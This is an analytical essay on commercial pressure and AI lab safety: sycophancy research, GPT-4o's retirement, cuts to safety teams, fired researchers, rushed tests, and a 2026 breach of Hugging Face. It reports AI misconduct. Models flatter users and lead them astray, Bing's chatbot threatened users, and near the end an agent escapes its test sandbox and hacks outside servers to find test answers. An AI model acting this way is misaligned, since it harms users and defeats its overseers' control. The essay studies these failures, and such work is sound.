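After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15%, or 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the two groups may overlap. These figures don't establish whether ChatGPT caused the users' problems, and some of them were surely unwell before they started using it.

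The Code Orange memo is evidence of what managers wanted, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI made the model less safe to get it. In mid-October Altman wrote that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and OpenAI let users choose a friendlier personality. The company may have been careful and relaxed only restrictions it no longer needed, or it may have been worried and given customers back what they missed. The memo makes the second explanation more plausible, but OpenAI could have had both motives.

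### Experiments on flattering answers

Researchers can test more directly whether people prefer a chatbot that takes their side. The largest such study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which readers had blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

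The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to support the participant's actions or to object to them.

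| Effect of a supportive reply, compared with a critical one | Imagined dispute, two experiments | Own conflict, live chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants rated the supportive chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality than the other chatbot's, in both the first imagined dispute and the live chat. Participants were also 13% more willing to use the supportive chatbot again for similar questions. An A/B test between the two would presumably have favoured the supportive chatbot, even though it made people less willing to apologise.

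However, the comparison exaggerates the problem. In the live chat, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would want something between flattery and scolding. The conflicts were also ambiguous, so the critical chatbot may have been unfair to some participants, who had good reason to rate it lower. Participants might have rated a third chatbot that gave balanced advice much higher than the critical one.

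The experiments also measured intentions after a single conversation, so we don't know whether anyone went on to apologise less. The comparison of 11 models is limited because its main measure left out answers that took no explicit position on the user's behaviour. For general requests for advice, a median of 885 out of 3,027 answers per model remained, although Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the answers in other ways.

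In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers varied the tone of the replies as well as their content, making some sound like a close friend and others like a machine. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. If this holds more widely, a lab could make a chatbot warm without making it sycophantic, though a chatbot with a cold tone could still mislead people by agreeing with them.

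### What Claude's users gave a thumbs-up

Ratings given in experiments may differ from the clicks that AI labs collect from users. In January 2026, shortly before he left Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma published a study that used the company's own data. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that might "disempower" users, meaning that they could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent the message almost word for word, and came back for the next one.

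The researchers used an automatic system to classify 1.5 million conversations so that nobody needed to read them. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. That is still many people for a product with millions of users.

Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. This was true of all three kinds of risk.

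In conversations that contained signs of actual harm, users gave far fewer thumbs-up than average if they had apparently acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. These conversations often included regret, such as "it wasn't me" from people who had sent messages that Claude wrote. However, users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. People can complain about a harm once they notice it, but someone who believes a false theory thinks the chatbot helped them discover the truth.

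These findings are observational. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, the classifiers made mistakes, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Risky conversations also became more common in the rated sample during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the people choosing to leave ratings had changed.

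The team also tested a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the scoring model to pick the best from batches of different sizes. If it had favoured disempowering answers, as users apparently did, it would have picked them more often from larger batches, which contained more of them. The rate hardly changed, which suggests that training a scoring model on broader standards can remove some of the bias in raw clicks. This is only mildly encouraging, because the scoring model did not discourage disempowering answers either.

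### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

Labs also treat frequent use as a sign of approval. In March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published two linked studies that give some reason for caution.

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28.

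People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. They also scored higher for emotional dependence on the chatbot and for compulsive use.

The researchers did not randomly assign how much participants used ChatGPT, so this doesn't show that more use made people lonely. Participants having a bad month may have talked to it more. Loneliness and time spent with others both fell slightly across the trial as a whole, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

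The results for voice suggest that engaging design is not always harmful. Participants with the engaging voice used ChatGPT the most, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Yet for a given amount of use, they were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than the text group. These advantages tended to disappear among heavier users. A manager who looked only at minutes of use would have chosen the engaging voice, which might have been reasonable for most participants.

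The second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at ordinary customers. It analysed more than 3 million conversations automatically, collected 4,076 survey responses, and compared the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of its other users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them, though only a minority of either group saw it as a friend.

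The survey reached only people who chose to answer a pop-up. The pop-up appeared on the website, although OpenAI had first offered the voice mode only on phones. Neither study measured flattery or the effect of rewarding users' clicks, but they are useful here because they show who the keenest users are. Average engagement rises both when a busy person finds ChatGPT useful for work and when a lonely person can't stop talking to it.

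### The protests over GPT-4o's retirement

Some users objected strongly when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. After a few days of protest, the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated that GPT-4o's 0.1% share of users was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The real number may well have been higher, since ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by then. Only paying customers could use GPT-4o, so its share among them was larger than 0.1%.

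The users who remained were devoted to GPT-4o. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users were planning street protests at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. One user wrote on X that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". People sent thousands of messages about the model during a live podcast on which Altman was a guest. Some tried to build their own copies of GPT-4o by training another model on its answers.

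Supporters defended GPT-4o for more varied reasons than the headlines suggested. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the August protest and found that some people had built GPT-4o into their work while others saw it as a companion. OpenAI's decision to take away their choice of model helped turn separate complaints into a movement. Of nearly 1,500 posts that Lai analysed, about a third described the model as more than a tool and 22% as a companion, according to the Free Press Journal. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, examined 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Many concerned how OpenAI managed the model, including its practice of moving sensitive conversations to a different model regardless of which one the user had selected. Turley confirmed this practice in September 2025. Both studies covered people who had joined a public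 argument, so they can't show what a typical GPT-4o user thought.

In a press release, the #keep4o community rejected the description of GPT-4o as "excessively flattering" or "emotionally dangerous". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of GPT generations, is sympathetic to the view that the protesters were grieving for a lost attachment rather than judging the new models rationally. This view may be right about some people, but it allows a company to treat any complaint as a symptom. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise their social skills. Losing such a chatbot is a real loss, even if using it also carried risks.

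The protests show how much some people valued GPT-4o, but not whether it was good for them, because people would protest the loss of a harmful habit in much the same way as the loss of a helpful tool.

OpenAI's decision to retire the model is evidence that a commercial lab does not always do what its keenest customers want. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a Wall Street Journal report that safety was part of the reason. Officials said in internal meetings that they struggled to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer ones. Still, OpenAI gave in when the protest was large and followed a troubled launch, and held firm when it risked losing few customers.

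### Whether better signals can repair the problem

Someone who favors learning from users can accept all this and reply that OpenAI measured approval badly. Instead of counting immediate clicks, a lab could ask people months later whether an answer had helped, have experts judge answers that users can't judge, and test specifically for flattery. OpenAI promised versions of all three in 2025.

The invented example above shows why this could work. If expert reviewers spotted the flattery and cut the flattering answer's main score from 0.6 to 0.3, user ratings would need about 56% of the weight, instead of a third, for that answer to win. Or if the lab collected ratings after six months, when the business had failed, and users then gave the frank answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.6, the frank answer would win whatever the weights.

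Ratings given later work well only if people find out what happened. Claude's users gave low marks when they regretted sending a message, but not when they had adopted a false belief. Someone who quarrels with a sister on a chatbot's advice may still be certain years later that the sister was to blame. A lab that updates its model every few weeks may also have replaced it before the delayed ratings arrive.

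Expert review can catch some of the problems that users' approval misses, but only if decision-makers act on it. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers were broadly right, but the company followed the results of an A/B test instead of their advice. A numerical test for sycophancy may help because managers find it harder to overrule a failed test than a feeling, but it will miss forms of flattery that nobody thought to include.

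There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI improved its models after the update. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at a Stanford University laboratory found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and at giving advice suited to a particular condition. Nina Vasan, who directs the laboratory, said GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT group that had worked with OpenAI also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but weaker when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Both weaknesses were serious because long conversations and dependence were central to the worst cases. OpenAI told the Times it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

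These tests covered only crisis handling. Cheng and colleagues tested everyday advice from a group of models that included GPT-5, and still found widespread flattery across the group. Both sets of results are more than a year old, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since. They are decent evidence that a lab can correct this kind of fault, but weak evidence about the models people use at the end of 2026.

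Independent experts judged GPT-5 safer, but some users called it cold, and within three months OpenAI's managers were worried about growth. Even if a lab stops relying on users' approval to train a model, that approval can still affect whether customers choose the model over a rival's.

OpenAI continued to consider users' preferences. Altman's memo announcing the Code Red of December 2025 called for better personalisation, according to the Search Engine Journal. The Wall Street Journal passages that ziyunli quotes compare the user signals behind GPT-4o's popularity with those Altman mentioned in the memo. Using such signals again was not necessarily a mistake, since a lab that ignored them would miss many ordinary faults. Whether it was a mistake depends on how much weight OpenAI gave them and what else it measured, and the company has not disclosed either in detail.

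By January 2026, ChatGPT users could choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI said that feedback from users who liked GPT-4o had directly shaped these changes. If Cheng and colleagues are right that tone alone has little effect on people's judgement, such controls could satisfy many of those users safely. That depends on whether a model set to be friendly still tells users when they are in the wrong, for example when they owe their sister an apology.

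## Whether research and safety teams lose staff, computing power and freedom to publish

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" over four years to the problem of controlling superintelligence. The promise appeared in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which also announced that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead a Superalignment team to solve the problem within those four years.

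Leike complained of shortages of computing power when he resigned ten months later. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), six people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. The team of about 25 published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

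Most of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped coming to work. The team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. But another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. If the majority are right, office politics explains part of the shortage, and commercial pressure explains less of it than Leike's remark about "shiny products" suggests.

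It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first and nearly everything in the last year. The announcement also pledged the computing power to the problem as a whole, and expected other teams to contribute. A later New Yorker investigation, summarised in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, put the team's share at 1–2%. That would have been on track under the most lenient schedule, but OpenAI dissolved the team in its first year. OpenAI worded the pledge so loosely that it may not have technically broken it, but the team's need to beg for chips suggests that it never had a fifth of the computing power.

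### Shares and totals

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full, safety's share of its computing power could have fallen steeply, because the pledge covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the pledge came to 20 units, however many the company bought afterwards. If OpenAI had 1,000 units by 2027, those 20 would be 2% of the total.

A fast-growing lab can cut the share of its budget that goes to safety and still spend more on safety. If the share falls from 20% to 5% while the budget grows tenfold, safety spending rises 2.5 times. But if the lab also goes from releasing five models a year to twenty, its safety spending per model falls by 37.5%.

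| Measure (invented example) | Before | After | Claim it can test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total safety budget | 20 | 50 | Sales pay for more safety research |
| Safety's share of the budget | 20% | 5% | Safety has lost priority |
| Safety budget per model released | 4 | 2.5 | Safety work is keeping up with the models |

A critic could point out that safety got only 30 of the 900 units added to this lab's budget. Total safety spending is the right measure for the claim that revenue pays for safety research no donor would fund, while safety's share of the budget is better for the claim that products crowd that research out. Neither measures whether the public is safer than before, which depends on how fast the danger grows. Safety spending per model is only a rough guide, since one very capable model may need more safety work than ten weak ones.

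The share of computing power that goes to safety is also a weak measure of priority because it can fall even when the safety staff get everything they ask for. A lab may use ten times as much computing power for training because its model is ten times bigger, while the work of asking the model dangerous questions and reading the answers hardly changes. This doesn't excuse OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team, which asked for more computing power and didn't get it.

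Headcounts are easier to interpret, at least when they fall. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that only about 16 of the company's roughly 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI and beyond remained by August 2024. Growth elsewhere in the company does not offset a loss like that. But Kokotajlo had left four months earlier, and his figure excludes people working on the safety of current models. After Leike's resignation, Altman and Greg Brockman put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about future ones. The company may therefore have moved resources from one kind of safety work to another, and total spending on safety could have risen while Leike's kind of research shrank.

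### Closing and merging teams

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety work and lost people who led it. It disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. Miles Brundage, who led a group on readiness for human-level AI, left that October. In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team and gave the team's head, Josh Achiam, the title "chief futurist", but he resigned five months later.

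Gizmodo thought Mission Alignment was the successor to Superalignment, but wasn't sure. OpenAI still had a separate Alignment team. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI was advertising jobs on that team, working on making models follow human intent even in hostile or high-stakes situations. The closure of Mission Alignment in February is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was doing less alignment research.

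OpenAI went further in July 2026, when it merged its safety teams into its research organisation. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head, reporting to Glaese. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

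Chen presented the merger as a promotion for safety. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) quotes him as saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. There is a good argument for this. Safety staff who first see a model when it is finished can add filters or ask for a delay, but both are expensive by then. If they are involved during training, they can change what the model learns. The flattering GPT-4o update came partly from a new reward signal, and a safety researcher with a say in the training might have objected to it weeks before anyone tested the result.

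Critics read the same reporting lines as a demotion. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a commentary on the reorganisation, points out that safety now reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen. A head of safety who wants a model held back may have to persuade two executives who are also responsible for building it. The commentary also quotes the memo in which Chen explains that the demands on safety are growing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence". Chen added that release cycles had become much shorter and that coordinating safety was harder than ever. Besides reorganising, the company could ease that problem by releasing models less often.

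Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster. Managing research and safety together probably helps with faults that researchers already want to fix, since the same people can find and correct them. It probably hurts when safety staff have to tell researchers that their model isn't ready. Holmström and Milgrom's work similarly suggests that merging makes most sense for tasks that support each other. We would learn more about the merger's effects from a serious disagreement between Jain and Chen than from an organisation chart.

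A month later, OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed about whether another team still existed. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026) repeated the story in *OpenAI preparedness team*, then added a reply from OpenAI that she admitted she should have sought beforehand. A spokesperson told her, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and listed research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain.

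The newspaper had described much the same arrangement, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The dispute is mostly about whether several specialists who report to the same person still count as a team. Constantin worried that no single group now looked at all the dangers together. That would matter if a model had moderate abilities in several fields that were alarming only in combination, although Jain could presumably have her specialists work together on such cases.

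Frequent reorganisation disrupts safety work even if each change is sensible. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at OpenAI for less than a year, also left that summer. It also cites a Wired report that the alignment teams for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation while those models were breaking out of their test environments. A new manager needs months to learn which tests are reliable and whose warnings to take seriously, and OpenAI may release several models in that time.

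### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni at the start of October 2026. The company said a thorough investigation "found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied firing anyone for raising concerns. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

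The three replied in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and give their own version of each case:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that was auditing the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. The letter maintains that OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation while it was under way, and that he tried to follow them.
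- Balesni was working with other companies on a joint commitment to keep AI models monitorable. He had discussed this with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

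Balesni's project is a good example of safety work that customers don't ask for. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so staff can check it for signs that a model is planning something harmful. The researchers wrote that this check was becoming less reliable, and that labs should not adopt designs that weaken it while they depend on it for safety. A lab that agreed would have to give up such a design even if it made the model faster or more capable.

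Outsiders can't tell who is right. After the letter appeared, OpenAI said its investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). That accusation is too vague to rebut, though employers often have legitimate reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. The three researchers have an interest in giving the most innocent explanation. There is also no direct evidence of a commercial motive, and a lab with no customers might also fire people for sharing its secrets.

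The effect of OpenAI's three dismissals on the remaining staff depends less on who is right than on how clear the rules are. If the rules are unclear, a cautious employee will tell outside auditors less than the rules allow. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state plainly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if the company had good grounds for all three dismissals.

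They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Researchers have some bargaining power at these companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, argues that the best ones are so scarce that they can pressure their employers, and that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised, and employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation to supporting some of it. But researchers' bargaining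 power comes mainly from their ability to build better models, so a specialist in monitoring a model's reasoning has less of it, unless colleagues who are harder to replace take the same side. Quite a few might, since Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed the summer's petition on pacing AI development.

### Research without an immediate product

OpenAI researchers outside safety have also struggled to get chips. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a February Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, draws on ten current and former employees who described resources moving from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits. Several people said that those working on anything other than language models often got nothing, or too little to find out whether an idea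 worked. The teams behind the image and video generators felt neglected, and the company had wound down other projects.

Chen rejected this description. He said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that staff had started themselves. He and the employees could both be right, because the employees were complaining about how OpenAI divides computing power within research. Developing the next language model is research too, and extremely expensive, so research could use most of the company's chips while somebody with an unrelated idea gets none.

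Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on models that reason step by step, wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it already knew. People close to him said the leadership refused him the staff and computing power, and he left in January 2026 after seven years. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, reportedly disagreed with his approach and thought the existing kind of language model was more promising. University departments have similar disagreements, but competition makes them harder to settle by trying both approaches, because a company that wants the best model every quarter has fewer chips to spare for ideas that may take years.

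The same report says Andrea Vallone, who led research on how the models should behave, moved to Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission, to protect the mental health of users who were growing attached to ChatGPT. It also says Tom Cunningham, an economist who helped write the large study of ChatGPT use, suggested before leaving that the company was drifting from impartial research towards work that promoted it. His concern is some reason for caution about OpenAI's later reports on how much its products help workers, though not a reason to doubt the message counts in his own study.

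Labs can cut products too. OpenAI shut the app for its video generator, Sora, citing a lack of computing power, and folded its OpenAI for Science division into other teams, according to Tokenfeed's *three executives exit openai as the org chart reorganizes itself*. A science tool called Prism went to the team behind Codex. Sora's closure shows how scarce chips were, but it is a poor example of products crowding out research because Sora already had users. Prism's move is closer to what critics fear, although scientists may get a better tool from a team with more engineers.

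### What the labs publish

Outsiders can at least count published papers. The most thorough count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), covers five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025.

The researchers searched a public research database for papers whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "language model" or "GPT", and added papers and research posts from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic. This produced 9,439 papers on generative AI. To find those on safety and reliability, they first searched for words such as "risk", "bias" and "evaluation", which cut the set roughly in half. They then used a language model to check the rest, which left 1,178 papers, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. They also used a model to sort these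 into eight categories by title and abstract. For most comparisons, they divided credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing, which Strauss and colleagues class as pre-deployment work. Universities had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias. The team also searched all the generative AI papers, not only those about safety, for words connected with risks in real use.

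| Papers, weighted by authorship (Strauss and colleagues) | Five companies | Six universities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Any of the high-risk areas | 67 (4%) | 217 (6%) |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive design | 6 | 16 |

Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives influence what companies study. A company that studies how its product harms customers may produce evidence for a lawsuit, and only the company has the records needed for such a study. This is consistent with the small number of papers on persuasion and flattery, which are problems a successful chatbot is particularly likely to have.

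The 4% of papers on concerns that arise after a product reaches the market is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, and most of the other 96% are not about safety. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary of its own research, wrongly claims that 96% of the companies' "safety" output stops at concerns that arise before that point. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6%, although they have no chatbot to sell. About 12% of the universities' generative AI papers concerned safety and reliability more broadly, compared with 16% of the companies'.

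Strauss and colleagues suggest two causes. One is commercial pressure, and the other is the belief, common among safety researchers, that the gravest danger comes from the model itself. People who fear that a future system will deceive its developers want the kind of alignment and testing research that the companies publish. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that labs neglected published research on harm to present users. It is not evidence that they neglected catastrophic risk, and if anything suggests the opposite.

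Research done before deployment is also hard to separate from research done after it. When the team had two language models examine the testing papers more closely, the models classified between 15% and 35% of them as dealing substantially with real use. Keyword searches also miss relevant papers. In March 2025 OpenAI and MIT published two studies of loneliness and emotional dependence among ChatGPT users, and neither title contains any of the words that the team used to find papers on behavioural risks. Strauss and colleagues also lacked citation data for the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. The OpenAI papers they did count had fewer than 18,000 in total.

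The main problem is that paper counts measure effort poorly, and better data would not fix this. One paper may take a student a month, while another takes thirty engineers a year. Much of a lab's safety work never becomes a paper. For example, staff may build a filter to block questions about biological weapons, and explaining exactly how it works would help people get around it. The study also left out system cards, where labs report many of their tests. Paper counts are a better measure of what outsiders can learn from a lab and check for themselves.

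By that standard, Google DeepMind was becoming less open. It wrote nearly two-thirds of the company papers in the study, but its output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, more than any other institution's except possibly Meta's. Strauss and colleagues cite press reports that DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons. They also point out that it changed from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini as Google moved more product teams into it. Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published less in 2024, though they had no competing chatbots, so something other than competition probably explains part of DeepMind's decline.

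Secrecy can help safety if a lab withholds a method for building more capable models, because its rivals may then take longer to build them. But the same restrictions do harm when they cover a discovery about how models fail, because other labs then have to find the fault themselves, possibly after their customers do. DeepMind's restrictions apparently affected this kind of research too, since Nicholas Carlini, who left over them, worked on security. In 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence on what researchers could publish about the risks of advanced AI.

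If commercial success pays for research, Anthropic should be the clearest example. Strauss and colleagues credit it with 62 papers, which other researchers had cited an average of 131 times each, compared with an average of 72 for Google DeepMind's. That is impressive for a young company, but the count ends in March 2025, before most of its growth. No research department could grow as fast as Anthropic's revenue has since then, so a fall in papers per dollar of revenue would mean little. It would matter more if Anthropic stopped publishing results that make its own product look bad. It was still publishing such results in January 2026, when Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that Claude's users were more likely to give a thumbs-up to conversations that risked leading them astray.

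## Whether launch dates override safety judgements

Safety researchers can have all the staff and chips they want and still lose an argument about when to launch. In early 2023, OpenAI lost one to Microsoft, its largest investor, which was about to add an early version of GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go more slowly, because the model needed more training and might give false or bizarre answers. Users in India, where Microsoft had tested a version of the chatbot, had already complained on a company forum that it was rude.

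Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway on 7 February. Within ten days, the chatbot had threatened several users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife, and Microsoft had limited conversations to five exchanges. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was open about the commercial motive. He told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google.

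The harm was mostly to Microsoft's reputation, and the limit on conversations removed much of the problem. But the case is unusually clear because the warning, the decision to go ahead and the predicted fault all became public.

### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI later faced similar complaints from its own staff. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. One employee said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The company admitted that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

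In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to assess new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), which summarises the report, attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares this with the six months that testers had for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious, not less.

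Testing can take less time without getting worse. GPT-4 was far more capable than any earlier model, so nobody knew what to look for, and OpenAI has since automated many of its checks. But automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and a week of testing would have missed some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities. One person who had worked on the model told the Financial Times that testers found them only two months in.

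A lab can also dismiss its testers' doubts when it has no deadline to meet. OpenAI did so that same month, when it released the flattering GPT-4o update because users liked it.

Google failed to report promptly or fully on the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and the public used it for three weeks before Google published a safety report on 16 April. That report was a short model card, which outside experts said gave too little detail to judge the model's risks. Google said it had tested the model before release, but at the Seoul summit in 2024 it had promised to be open about such tests.

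Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after its chatbot had praised Hitler in posts on the social network X, but didn't publish a model card until late August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI in public, which people at rival labs rarely do. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities.

Google and xAI may both have tested their models properly and just been slow to write up the results, but outsiders had no way of knowing. A report published after a launch can still help people decide whether to use the model, but it comes too late to persuade anyone to delay the launch.

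### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious failures of 2026 happened in tests rather than in products. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an agent escaped the test environment and spent five days breaking into outside computers to reach Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test's answers.

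Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report that OpenAI published in August. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords.

OpenAI had some warning. In May an internal team saw agents going online when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signs could have led it to act earlier.

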